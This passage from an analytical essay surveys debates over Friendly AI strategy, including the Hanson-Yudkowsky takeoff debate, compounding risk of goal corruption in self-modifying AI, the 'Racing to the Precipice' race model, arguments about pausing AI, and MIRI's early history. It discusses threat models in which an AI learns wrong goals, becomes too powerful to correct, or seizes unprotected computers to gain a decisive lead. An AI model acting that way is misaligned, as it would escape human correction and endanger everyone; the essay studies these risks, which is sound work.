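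Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought growth would be more gradual and more widely shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

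The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. If any team could have taken off, it should have been his. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it dramatically better at improving them. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant ideas aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

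Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was how fast the output of a process becomes an input to it. Engelbart's tools might save an engineer an hour, but they left the engineer's brain as it was, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves its own ability to make further improvements. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from the same debate, he added that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computing than a human, so a few programmers could teach it without help from a large community.

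Engelbart's failure is therefore a weak test of what would happen once an AI could replace the engineers. But Yudkowsky's reply assumes that somebody already has such an AI, and building one might take the thousands of small insights that Hanson described. In that case, many groups would probably get close at around the same time, and a good deal of AI research would be partly automated before any of them succeeded. Goertzel similarly expected fairly gradual progress until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before then. Gradual progress would give people some warning, which would help only if they could still make their existing systems safe.

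### Adding safety to a finished design

Yudkowsky thought they probably couldn't. He wrote in the same chapter that nobody can invent friendliness at the last moment and add it to a finished design. He compared the problem to the Y2K bug, which companies had to fix at great expense because earlier programmers had not planned for the year 2000. He worried about neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, because their users can't see how they reach decisions. He also worried about programs produced by artificial evolution, which do what their makers ask most of the time but may also do something else. In the worst case, the powerful techniques people had published could produce only unfriendly AI, and people would have to redo thirty years of research to get anything else.

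Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting at which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained their plans to Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose makers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about its behaviour. Steinhardt made the most useful objection. He said that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the beginning takes the least technical work, he added, but somebody then has to persuade AI developers to begin that way.

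If Steinhardt was right, adding safety late is possible but takes a lot of resources. That is still a reason to do safety research early, but it weakens the case against building anything in the meantime. Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique for turning an arbitrary powerful AI into a Friendly one, and he wasn't counting on anybody finding one. He did allow that people might reuse parts of an existing AI in a Friendly one.

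Another reason for doubt was that tests on a weak AI might reveal little about how it would behave once it became powerful. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrated this with a story about a neural network built to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. Researchers trained the network on half of their 200 photographs. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Army's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, but he thought this type of failure was common. He feared that an AI could similarly learn the wrong goals, and that its makers would find out only after it had become too powerful to correct.

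At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt doubted that a decision method that had worked 10,000 times would suddenly produce a disaster. He argued that a method that fragile would not work well in the first place, and that no single small part of the brain makes decisions alone. Yudkowsky answered that brains do go wrong outside the conditions they evolved for, as when people encounter high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt's point is a good one about competence, since an incompetent system will usually fail its tests. But a system can handle new conditions very well and still pursue the wrong goal, just as a person who overeats can be very good at finding food.

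### A small risk, many times over

Self-improvement makes the problem worse because each change is another chance to damage the AI's goals. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of an AI that changes its own code a million times.

Suppose each change has the same small probability *p* of corrupting the goals, whatever happened at the other changes. The goals survive one change with probability 1 − *p*. They survive two with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one corruption is therefore

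1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is small this is very close to 1 − *e*^(−*np*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. If the risk per change is one in a million, the results are:

| Number of changes | Chance of at least one corruption |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically certain |

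To keep the total risk over a billion changes down to 1%, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion. Testing can't establish a figure that low, because 95% confidence would take roughly 300 billion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real changes. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky said he would trust a thousand successful trials to predict the next one if all of them came from the same barrel, but he didn't think that trials on a weak AI and changes to a superintelligent one did.

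The calculation assumes that every change carries the same independent risk, which may be false for several reasons. One is that most changes may be unable to affect the goals. Yudkowsky said that in a Friendly AI he wouldn't care how a program found a mathematical proof, so long as a reliable checker confirmed it and the program couldn't break out and damage the rest of the system. If only one change in a thousand can affect the goals, a million changes include only a thousand risky ones, and the total risk falls from 63% to 0.1%.

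The risk per change may also fall as the AI gets better at programming. If the first change has a one-in-a-thousand risk of corruption and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never reaches 0.2%. If the risk falls more slowly, so that the tenth change has a tenth of the original risk and the hundredth has a hundredth, corruption is eventually certain, but the total risk after a billion changes is only about 2%. The risk could instead rise if the AI moves on to larger, untried changes.

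Errors may also share a cause. If the AI checks all its changes by one method, and there is a 1% chance that the method is unsound, the total risk from that source is at most 1%, however many changes it makes. Yudkowsky's remedy also relies on a single method. He described how engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors. They guide a computer program through a formal proof, and a simple checker confirms each step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI that could prove in this way that each rewrite kept its goals would not add a new risk with each one. The remaining risk is that the checker is wrong or that the proof concerns the wrong property, and either mistake could affect every rewrite.

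Finally, a corrupted AI might notice the damage and repair it, as Yudkowsky's 2001 design required. If it catches 99% of corruptions before they spread, the effective risk per change falls a hundredfold. This helps only if the corruption leaves the AI able and willing to look for it.

The formula therefore shows that "very unlikely to go wrong" is not good enough for an AI that keeps rewriting itself in the same way. It doesn't show that self-improving AIs are nearly certain to go wrong, since nobody knows *p* or whether it stays the same. Goertzel doubted that proofs would help in either case. He argued that a proof about an ideal computer can't establish anything for certain about a physical machine, because physicists keep revising the laws of physics. He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

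### Theory before experiment

Yudkowsky wanted people to begin early because he thought the foundations of Friendly AI would take years to lay. Some of that work has to be done in sequence, however many people join in. He also thought AI researchers were bad at judging how long things take. In 1955 the scientists who first used the name "artificial intelligence" proposed a two-month, ten-person summer study at Dartmouth College on problems including language, abstract thought and self-improvement. They thought they could make a significant advance, and they didn't mention safety. Half a century later, Yudkowsky searched for technical work on friendliness and found mostly short non-technical papers whose only major source in common was Asimov's stories.

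Few people were available to do the work, and there was little agreement on what kind of people were needed. Muehlhauser told the 2013 meeting that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and the Institute was running workshops to find them. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the right skills, and it is hard to train researchers years in advance without knowing what they will need to know.

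Goertzel preferred to learn from early systems. His essay proposed starting with artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers and assistants for scientists. Researchers would study how these systems behaved and use the results to build a theory of intelligence and ethics. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everybody and stop dangerous technologies.

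Scientists usually learn by developing theory and experiment together, and even the Institute needed some of this. Muehlhauser expected to learn certain things about the strategic situation only by trying to build Friendly AI, not "from a philosopher's chair". But Goertzel's last step, in which humanity decides together whether to pause, is hard to reconcile with his claim a few paragraphs later that humanity will never voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, people would continue developing AGI even if the experiments showed that it was too dangerous.

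Goertzel also thought that delaying AGI would lead to deaths. After he wrote about his AGI project, commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof of friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. He replied that people who avoid building a beneficial AGI because of speculative fears are killing his grandmother, since AGI could cure diseases. Both sides could only guess at the harms they were comparing. Goertzel was right that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show that it's likely, but people can want protection against an unlikely disaster, and he accepted in his own essay that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity.

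The argument for preparing in advance has continued after the original dispute and now covers institutions as well as machines. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that events may move too fast for long deliberation or trial and error. It argues that even an aligned superintelligence would arrive too late to help with some problems, and its examples of work to begin early include agreements on how to share power once AGI exists.

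### An imperfect design that is ready sooner

Safety research might also take so long that the perfect design isn't finished in time. In 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, two writers close to the Institute, compared a project that has a 10% chance of producing a completely safe AI to one that has a 40% chance of producing a design that is 40% safe. The second, less ambitious project has the better chance of a safe outcome, at 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

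Yudkowsky replied that the imperfect design's true chance of being safe was close to zero. Given Fox and Sotala's other figures, that chance must be at least 25% for the design to match the perfect one, so their conclusion reverses if he was even roughly right. His view follows partly from the compounding argument, since a design with a noticeable chance of failure at each change won't last long. At the meeting later that year, he also argued that anyone who understood a complicated AI well enough to know it had a 90% chance of working could almost certainly get it to 99.99999% with slightly more effort, so he was very sceptical of anyone who claimed 90%. He didn't believe that statistical testing could reach even that figure.

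That reply works if the 40% describes a machine known to be unreliable, like a parachute that fails to open six times in ten. Nobody should jump with that parachute when a little more sewing would fix it. But the 40% may instead express doubt about how hard the problem is. Perhaps there is a 40% chance that simple safeguards are enough for any AI people are likely to build, and a 60% chance that they are useless. More work on the same safeguards would then leave the estimate at 40%. Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate depends on being confident that friendliness is hard, which is a large part of what he and his critics disagreed about.

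The comparison also leaves out what happens when a project fails. If the careful group isn't ready in time, somebody else may build an AI with no safeguards, and imperfect safeguards would then have been well worth having. Fox and Sotala's numbers are best read as an example of how a small chance of a perfect result can be worth less than a larger chance of an imperfect one, not as estimates based on measurements.

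### Whether the first system settles the outcome

How many groups have to get friendliness right depends on what one bad AI could do. If any careless project could destroy the world, every project would always have to be careful. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up, and considered it hopeless. If good AIs and human institutions could contain an occasional bad AI, only most projects would have to be careful. If the first AI to reach some critical level gains a permanent lead, only one group has to get friendliness right, but it has to do so on the first attempt and before everybody else.

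He thought the first AI probably would gain such a lead. His example was the human species, which crossed several thresholds slightly before its relatives and ended up with all the technology. He also argued that planning for this case was safer even if he was wrong. The technical work would still be useful in a world of slow growth, whereas a plan that relied on slow growth would fail completely if one AI quickly pulled ahead.

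This argument is convincing about knowledge, which people can use however fast AI improves, but less so about behaviour. A group that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to be secretive and to hurry, and secrecy and haste could do harm if no group was going to take everything.

Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect the size of a winner's lead, using lawnmower and mobile phone makers as his model. Leads tend to be larger when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and smaller when competitors can copy the leader, buy parts from one another or own shares in one another. He noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but that farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily. He advised anyone worried about a single dominant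 AI to encourage the factors that keep leads small.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. Engelbart had been happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values would be less willing to share. An AI that took over all the poorly protected computers on the internet could also keep other AIs from using them. He might have added that Hanson's advice has a drawback. Leaks make it less likely that one group will rule everybody, but they also give powerful techniques to careless groups. Whether people should want more leaks depends on which of these dangers they fear more.

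### Smarter people first

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote regularly on LessWrong, accepted most of the case for solving friendliness first, but argued in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* that people as they are probably can't solve it. He reasoned that building any superintelligence must require some minimum level of intelligence, and that there must be another level below which the chance of building a Friendly AI is negligible. Humans seemed to him barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also clever enough to build a Friendly one.

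He therefore proposed to increase the number of geniuses, by cloning or by choosing among embryos, and to delay AI until they had grown up. Another possibility was to copy human minds into computers and improve them there. He thought that trying to build Friendly AI in the meantime might do harm. It would encourage competitors and leak ideas to careless groups, and its builders might produce an unfriendly AI by accident. It would also be awkward to campaign for a delay in AI while building one. In the comments, Dai suggested that researchers work only on subjects that are no use for building an unfriendly AI, such as the nature of ethics. He thought decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was riskier.

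Yudkowsky considered enhancement in his 2008 chapter and doubted that it would come in time. Running a copy of a brain takes more computing power than the brain uses, and improving the copy would require a detailed understanding of how it works. Anyone with that much computing power and knowledge could probably build an AI first. He compared the plan to making a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird. Brains didn't evolve for people to modify them, and a small change in brain chemistry can already cause madness. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people solved the problem first, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a safe and easy method. But he didn't want others to stop work on friendliness while they waited.

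He had claimed that waiting would help only in a small range of cases. Dai answered that the range might be large. If enhancement and unfriendly AI are about equally hard, and Friendly AI is much harder, then every researcher who works on friendliness leaves one fewer to speed up enhancement.

In the comments, another reader pointed out that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. A species barely clever enough to build windmills might eventually build space shuttles, given enough time and a stable civilisation. Dai replied that people didn't have that much time, and that he was thinking of the next hundred years at most. Another commenter said that very clever people might decide to speed AI up, so getting them to work on safety would be an alignment problem in its own right. Dai expected cleverer people to see the danger more clearly. That is plausible, but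 many very clever people in the history of AI didn't see it.

The strongest objection is probably that such a programme would take too long. A child born through one in 2012 would still be at school in 2026. Enhancement by birth could work only if AI took several more decades or if people managed to delay it, and Yudkowsky thought slowing down a technology was far harder than speeding one up.

### How proponents judged narrow AI

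Proponents of Friendly AI did not want to stop work on narrow systems, but they trusted some kinds more than others. At the meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Amodei described the kind of vision system Google might release within ten or twenty years, able to guide a plane or a robot, and asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI even though nobody could follow exactly how it classified what it saw. Yudkowsky said he would, provided that people understood the learning method and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about a method that chose actions directly, most of all if those actions included changes to the AI itself. Amodei thought a capable AI would understand the limits of its vision system and allow for them.

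Yudkowsky regarded nearly all the machine learning of 2013 as harmless at its existing level of power, but said he would be much more worried about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon. His reassurance therefore depended on the hardware as well as the algorithms, and computers kept getting faster. In the 2008 chapter he had joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

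Others hoped that narrow AI would be useful enough to make AGI less urgent. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* described a program that could find the best input to any mathematical function. It might help cure diseases and design the machinery for copying minds, but it would have no goals concerning the real world. Dai was inclined to be more pessimistic. Goertzel, who was building AGI, worried more about narrow AI than the Institute did. He listed it among the technologies that could wipe out humanity, and hoped that AGI would protect people from it.

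Narrow AI could also be dangerous by leading to unsafe AGI. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", built by people who wanted it to work and had not designed it for safety. Every better vision or language program would then be a possible component of AGI, even if it was harmless on its own. Neural networks, which Yudkowsky had singled out in 2006 as powerful and opaque, later became the basis of the most capable general systems. Safety researchers then had to work on systems whose makers didn't fully understand them, which Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid.

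## Formal models of races and lead time

Friendliness comes before advanced AI if somebody finishes the safety work before anybody finishes a dangerous machine. People can try to speed up the safety work or delay the dangerous machine, and they often disagree about which to attempt because they make different, unstated assumptions. A formal model can show which assumptions make the order matter, but it cannot show how likely a disaster is.

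### How far anyone can change the order of inventions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild. He thought people could affect how fast technologies arrive and potentially their order, though he added that how much influence they have depends on who they are.

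He wanted vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before many countries could attack with it. He also wanted superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help them with other dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The first statement of the principle was therefore partly an argument for hurrying to build superintelligence, though others later used the principle to argue that AI should wait.

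The physicist Michael Nielsen suspected that few people would still agree with Bostrom about this. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he argued that it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. AI safety research can be just as hard to classify. A method that makes an AI reliably follow instructions prevents accidents, but it also makes the AI more useful, which attracts money to build stronger ones.

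In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the objection that slowing a technology is futile because somebody will develop it eventually. *Differential technological development*, a summary written for the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his answer that even if all important technologies do arrive, it still matters when they arrive, who develops them and in what circumstances. For example, if dangerous AI is due in 2050 and the safety work in 2060, delaying the AI by eleven years would do as much good as banning it permanently.

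Delays of that length have happened. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including vaccines against strep A. The US banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Long delays can also happen without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. A laboratory that broke the vaccine ban would have endangered only its volunteers, but if one AI project can determine the outcome for everyone, a delay has to hold for every project.

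### A race between teams that could all be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams want to be the first to build advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the model, and Carl Shulman was then a research fellow at MIRI.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking precautions slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

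A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In an example with two teams, the maximum capability is 1.5, the enmity is 1, and the teams' actual capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.75. If one team cut its level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of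 0.005. The gain and loss are equal, so the team has no reason to change its safety level. At complete safety, the same cut would gain 0.0067 and still lose 0.005, so neither team stays there. Because both teams choose the same safety level, the more capable one wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team still wins, but at a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. Weaker teams cut precautions more because they are less likely to win otherwise.

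If both teams know everything, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its margin, 0.3. At a safety level of 0.4, for example, the weaker team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.1. That would give the weaker team only about a one-in-ten chance of success, but at an enmity of 1 it prefers that chance to letting its rival succeed. The leader therefore drops to 0.3, where the weaker team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

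Those figures are for one particular pair of teams. The formulas in the paper give these averages over all the capabilities that teams might have, with the maximum still at 1.5:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

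More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case, and so does adding teams at this level of capability. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

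Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model take the most care when they know nothing, even about themselves. They compared this lack of knowledge to AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If the comparison is right, the race should become more dangerous as AI gets closer and teams learn where they stand.

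In this example, teams that share what they know face slightly more risk than teams that keep it private when enmity is high, and less when it is low. As enmity approaches zero, sharing removes nearly all the risk, but private knowledge still leaves about 15% with two teams. A weak team that can't see what the others are doing expects still weaker ones to take even less care, so it cuts its own precautions to avoid losing to them.

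The model also gives a reason to doubt Hanson's advice to encourage whatever keeps leads small, because a leader whose rivals are close behind has no time for precautions. A careful group that enters the race, as the Singularity Institute proposed to do, usually increases the danger by adding a team, unless it is so far ahead that the others can't catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers, joint projects, building trust, and choosing technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little. They recognised that secrecy, which sometimes leads to better outcomes in their model, makes trust harder to build.

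Every team in the model can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score. This leaves out Yudkowsky's main worry, that nobody knew how to build a safe AI at any speed. The model describes the situation after somebody has solved friendliness, when teams may still leave the solution out because it slows them down.

The model can nevertheless show one benefit of doing safety research early, though the paper doesn't work this out. Suppose that earlier research halves the penalty for safety, so that complete safety takes only half a point off a team's score. This has the same effect on the risk as doubling every team's capability. With two teams at an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 25% to zero if teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, from 50% to 15% if they know only their own, and from 52% to 30% if they know everyone's. Safety research can therefore greatly reduce the risk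 without any team slowing down or becoming less selfish, so long as all of them can use the results.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

Research that makes safety easier to achieve has to be ready in time. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, suggested that economic growth might make this less likely. He thought friendliness research was more mathematical than work on unfriendly AI and depended more on insights that build on one another. An unfriendly AI could be put together from many pieces, so large numbers of people could work on it at once, and it would probably also benefit more from computing power. Because growth brings more AI researchers and computers, he argued, it would help unfriendly AI more.

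This invented example uses the two growth rates he asked about. Capability work needs 40,000 person-years. A thousand researchers are doing it, and their number grows with the economy. Safety work has 30 steps that must be done one after another, and each takes a year however many people are available.

| | Economy grows 1% a year | Economy grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work is finished | after 34 years | after 24 years |
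| Safety work is finished | after 30 years | after 30 years |
| Result | safety is 4 years early | safety is 6 years late |

Late funding does little good in the fast-growing economy. Moving a tenth of the capability researchers to safety at the start would delay dangerous AI by less than two years, and the safety work would still take 30 years. Starting the safety work six years earlier would solve the problem. If making AI friendly takes a long sequence of steps, this is a strong argument for starting before anyone needs the results.

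The result depends entirely on safety work being more sequential than capability work. If safety work instead needs 350 person-years from ten researchers whose number also grows with the economy, it finishes first at both growth rates. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that an economic slowdown affecting everything equally only delays the same outcome.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply on LessWrong, makes a more basic objection. When an economy grows but its population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have had to do in parallel, which helps with work that is hard to divide. Suppose that in the example the number of researchers stays at 1,000 and each of them, including those working on safety, gets 4% more done each year than the year before. Capability work still takes 24 years, but the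 30 safety steps take only 20. The reply allows that growth might speed up other activities without helping people think. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires growth to bring more researchers or better computers without making safety researchers much faster.

Other commenters doubted that friendliness research had reached the point where adding people stops helping. One argued that chip research was more likely to have run out of gains from extra money, since companies were already spending enormous sums on chips and hardly anyone was paying for friendliness research. Another suggested that institutions such as peer review let many people share work that would otherwise have to be done in sequence.

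A third commenter rejected the argument because it relied on a long chain of claims, each with at most even odds, and put the probability that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions and ignoring other ways it could happen, as someone might have done with the Moon landing. He was right, but this isn't evidence that friendliness work is sequential, and he supported that claim with little beyond his impression of the subject.

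He asked only whether a good person should seek or avoid chances to help growth along. He thought any effect he could have was very small, and he didn't propose to damage the economy. Several commenters feared that stagnation would make societies more bitter and less willing to cooperate or listen to warnings. Growth could also raise one kind of risk for a time and lower it later. *Existential risk and economic growth* presents a formal model covering several centuries, and a reader commenting on it noted that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. For anyone who expects AGI within that time, a later fall in risk may not help.

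### What a pause can achieve

If people slowed only AI and let the rest of the economy grow, computers would keep improving. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a dollar will buy 32 times as much of it by the end of a ten-year ban on building large AI systems. Anyone who resumed the work then, or had never stopped, might make several years' worth of progress very quickly. Safety researchers would have gained ten years from the ban, but might lose some of that time to the faster progress afterwards.

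In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered a proposal for powerful countries to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. They expected chips and algorithms to keep improving in the meantime, until developers no longer needed a giant data centre to surpass the existing frontier. They concluded that deterrence would probably slow AI for a time but not stop it permanently.

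A slowdown could also come too early to be useful, because safety researchers may need advanced systems to study. Suppose that, in the economy that grows by 1% a year, the last 10 of the 30 safety steps require a system that will exist only when capability work is 80% complete. That system arrives after 28 years, the dangerous AI after 34, and the safety work finishes after 38, four years too late. If the number of capability researchers never grew, the system would arrive after 32 years, the dangerous AI after 40, and the safety work would finish after 42. Decades of slower progress would shorten the gap by only two years. In the growing economy, pausing capability work for slightly more than four years once the system exists would close the gap entirely.

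This is the best argument for getting as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stopping to do the safety work, a plan Grace includes among the objections she had heard to slowing AI down. To carry out the plan, people must recognise when to stop and be able to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss both conditions using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most capable AI it could handle safely. The developer is safe only while its safety range is ahead of its capability frontier. Tests can show that the frontier is about to pass the range, but this is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

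Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that speed does harm even if safety research depends on advanced systems. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it, so they have done less safety work by the time they reach each new level. This argument is convincing if other conditions stay the same, but it would be weaker if a race also brought much more money for safety, or if AI systems came to do most of the safety research and did it better with each generation.

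### Whether to race a rival who might also race

No country can count on a late pause unless its rivals pause too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the view that the United States should race because China will, and describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They then change the payoffs in two steps. The numbers are invented, and the paper tells readers to rely only on their order. For one of the two countries they are:

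| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The dangers include losing control of an AI, preventive war and nuclear instability. Doubts about whether the leader could dominate mostly concern the size of its lead. Controlling the world might require an AI at level 30 when rivals are at level 15, and a one-level lead might achieve very little. A rival could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

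The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a country whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing. But with the last row's payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. So a country that can't influence its rival and thinks there is any chance the rival will race should race.

The argument against racing therefore depends on influence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the payoffs are taken literally, this influence has to be considerable. If the rival is, for example, 90% likely to race against a country that races, holding back is better only if it brings that chance below 60%. They propose to lower the chance through agreements with inspections and penalties, and perhaps through deterrence. They add that in 2025 the two countries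 weren't yet racing for AGI, since governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between leading laboratories, so a country that began to race might provoke the other into racing too.

They also set aside a possibility that would strengthen their case. If a race is likely enough to end in human extinction, a country may do better to hold back and let its rival win, even when the rival is certain to race. The decision would depend on whether a government feared the AI more than it feared the other government, and leaders may disagree about that even if they accept the rest of the model.

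### The numbers nobody has measured

Armstrong and colleagues assumed their values for capability and enmity, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum invented their payoffs. Yudkowsky gave no figures for how much friendliness work must be done in sequence. These models therefore cannot be used to estimate how much safer the world would be with one fewer laboratory or ten more years.

Some of the race model's missing numbers would be easier to find than others. A company could record how long its safety work delays a release, which would be a rough measure of how much speed it gives up for safety. To use the model, it would also need to know how much each month of delay reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and there is no series of past catastrophes from which to estimate that. Enmity is harder to measure, because a laboratory that says it would be happy for a careful rival to win may feel differently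 when that rival is about to win.

The number of sequential steps in safety research may be impossible to know in advance. Historians can count the steps that led to a mathematical proof because the proof is finished, but researchers who haven't solved friendliness can't tell whether they are on the third step of five or of fifty. They may also learn only later that one of the steps was unnecessary.

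## Case histories: organisations that meant to put safety first

Researchers can assume in a formal model that a careful team stays careful, but real organisations change their minds and lose staff. The Singularity Institute set out to solve friendliness and then build the first AGI, and each time it changed course it published posts explaining why. The posts are the institute's own accounts, written partly for donors, but outsiders can use them to compare what it expected with what happened.

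### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. If that were true, nobody would need to do safety research first, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be good, and delay would only postpone its benefits.

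While working on how to make an AI Friendly, Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was completely wrong. MIRI dates its turn to safety to about 2003, but he had published *Creating Friendly AI* two years earlier, so he was studying the problem before the institute made it the priority. He deserves credit for giving up the belief on which he had founded the organisation. But for about three years, sincere people who thought about AI all day wanted to build it as fast as they could, for a reason they later rejected. Anyone who plans to rely on a careful group has to allow for mistakes of that size.

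From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in clear thinking, but it still meant to build a Friendly AI itself. In a talk that first appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build one. He summarised the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) transcribed the talk.

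### Mathematics first

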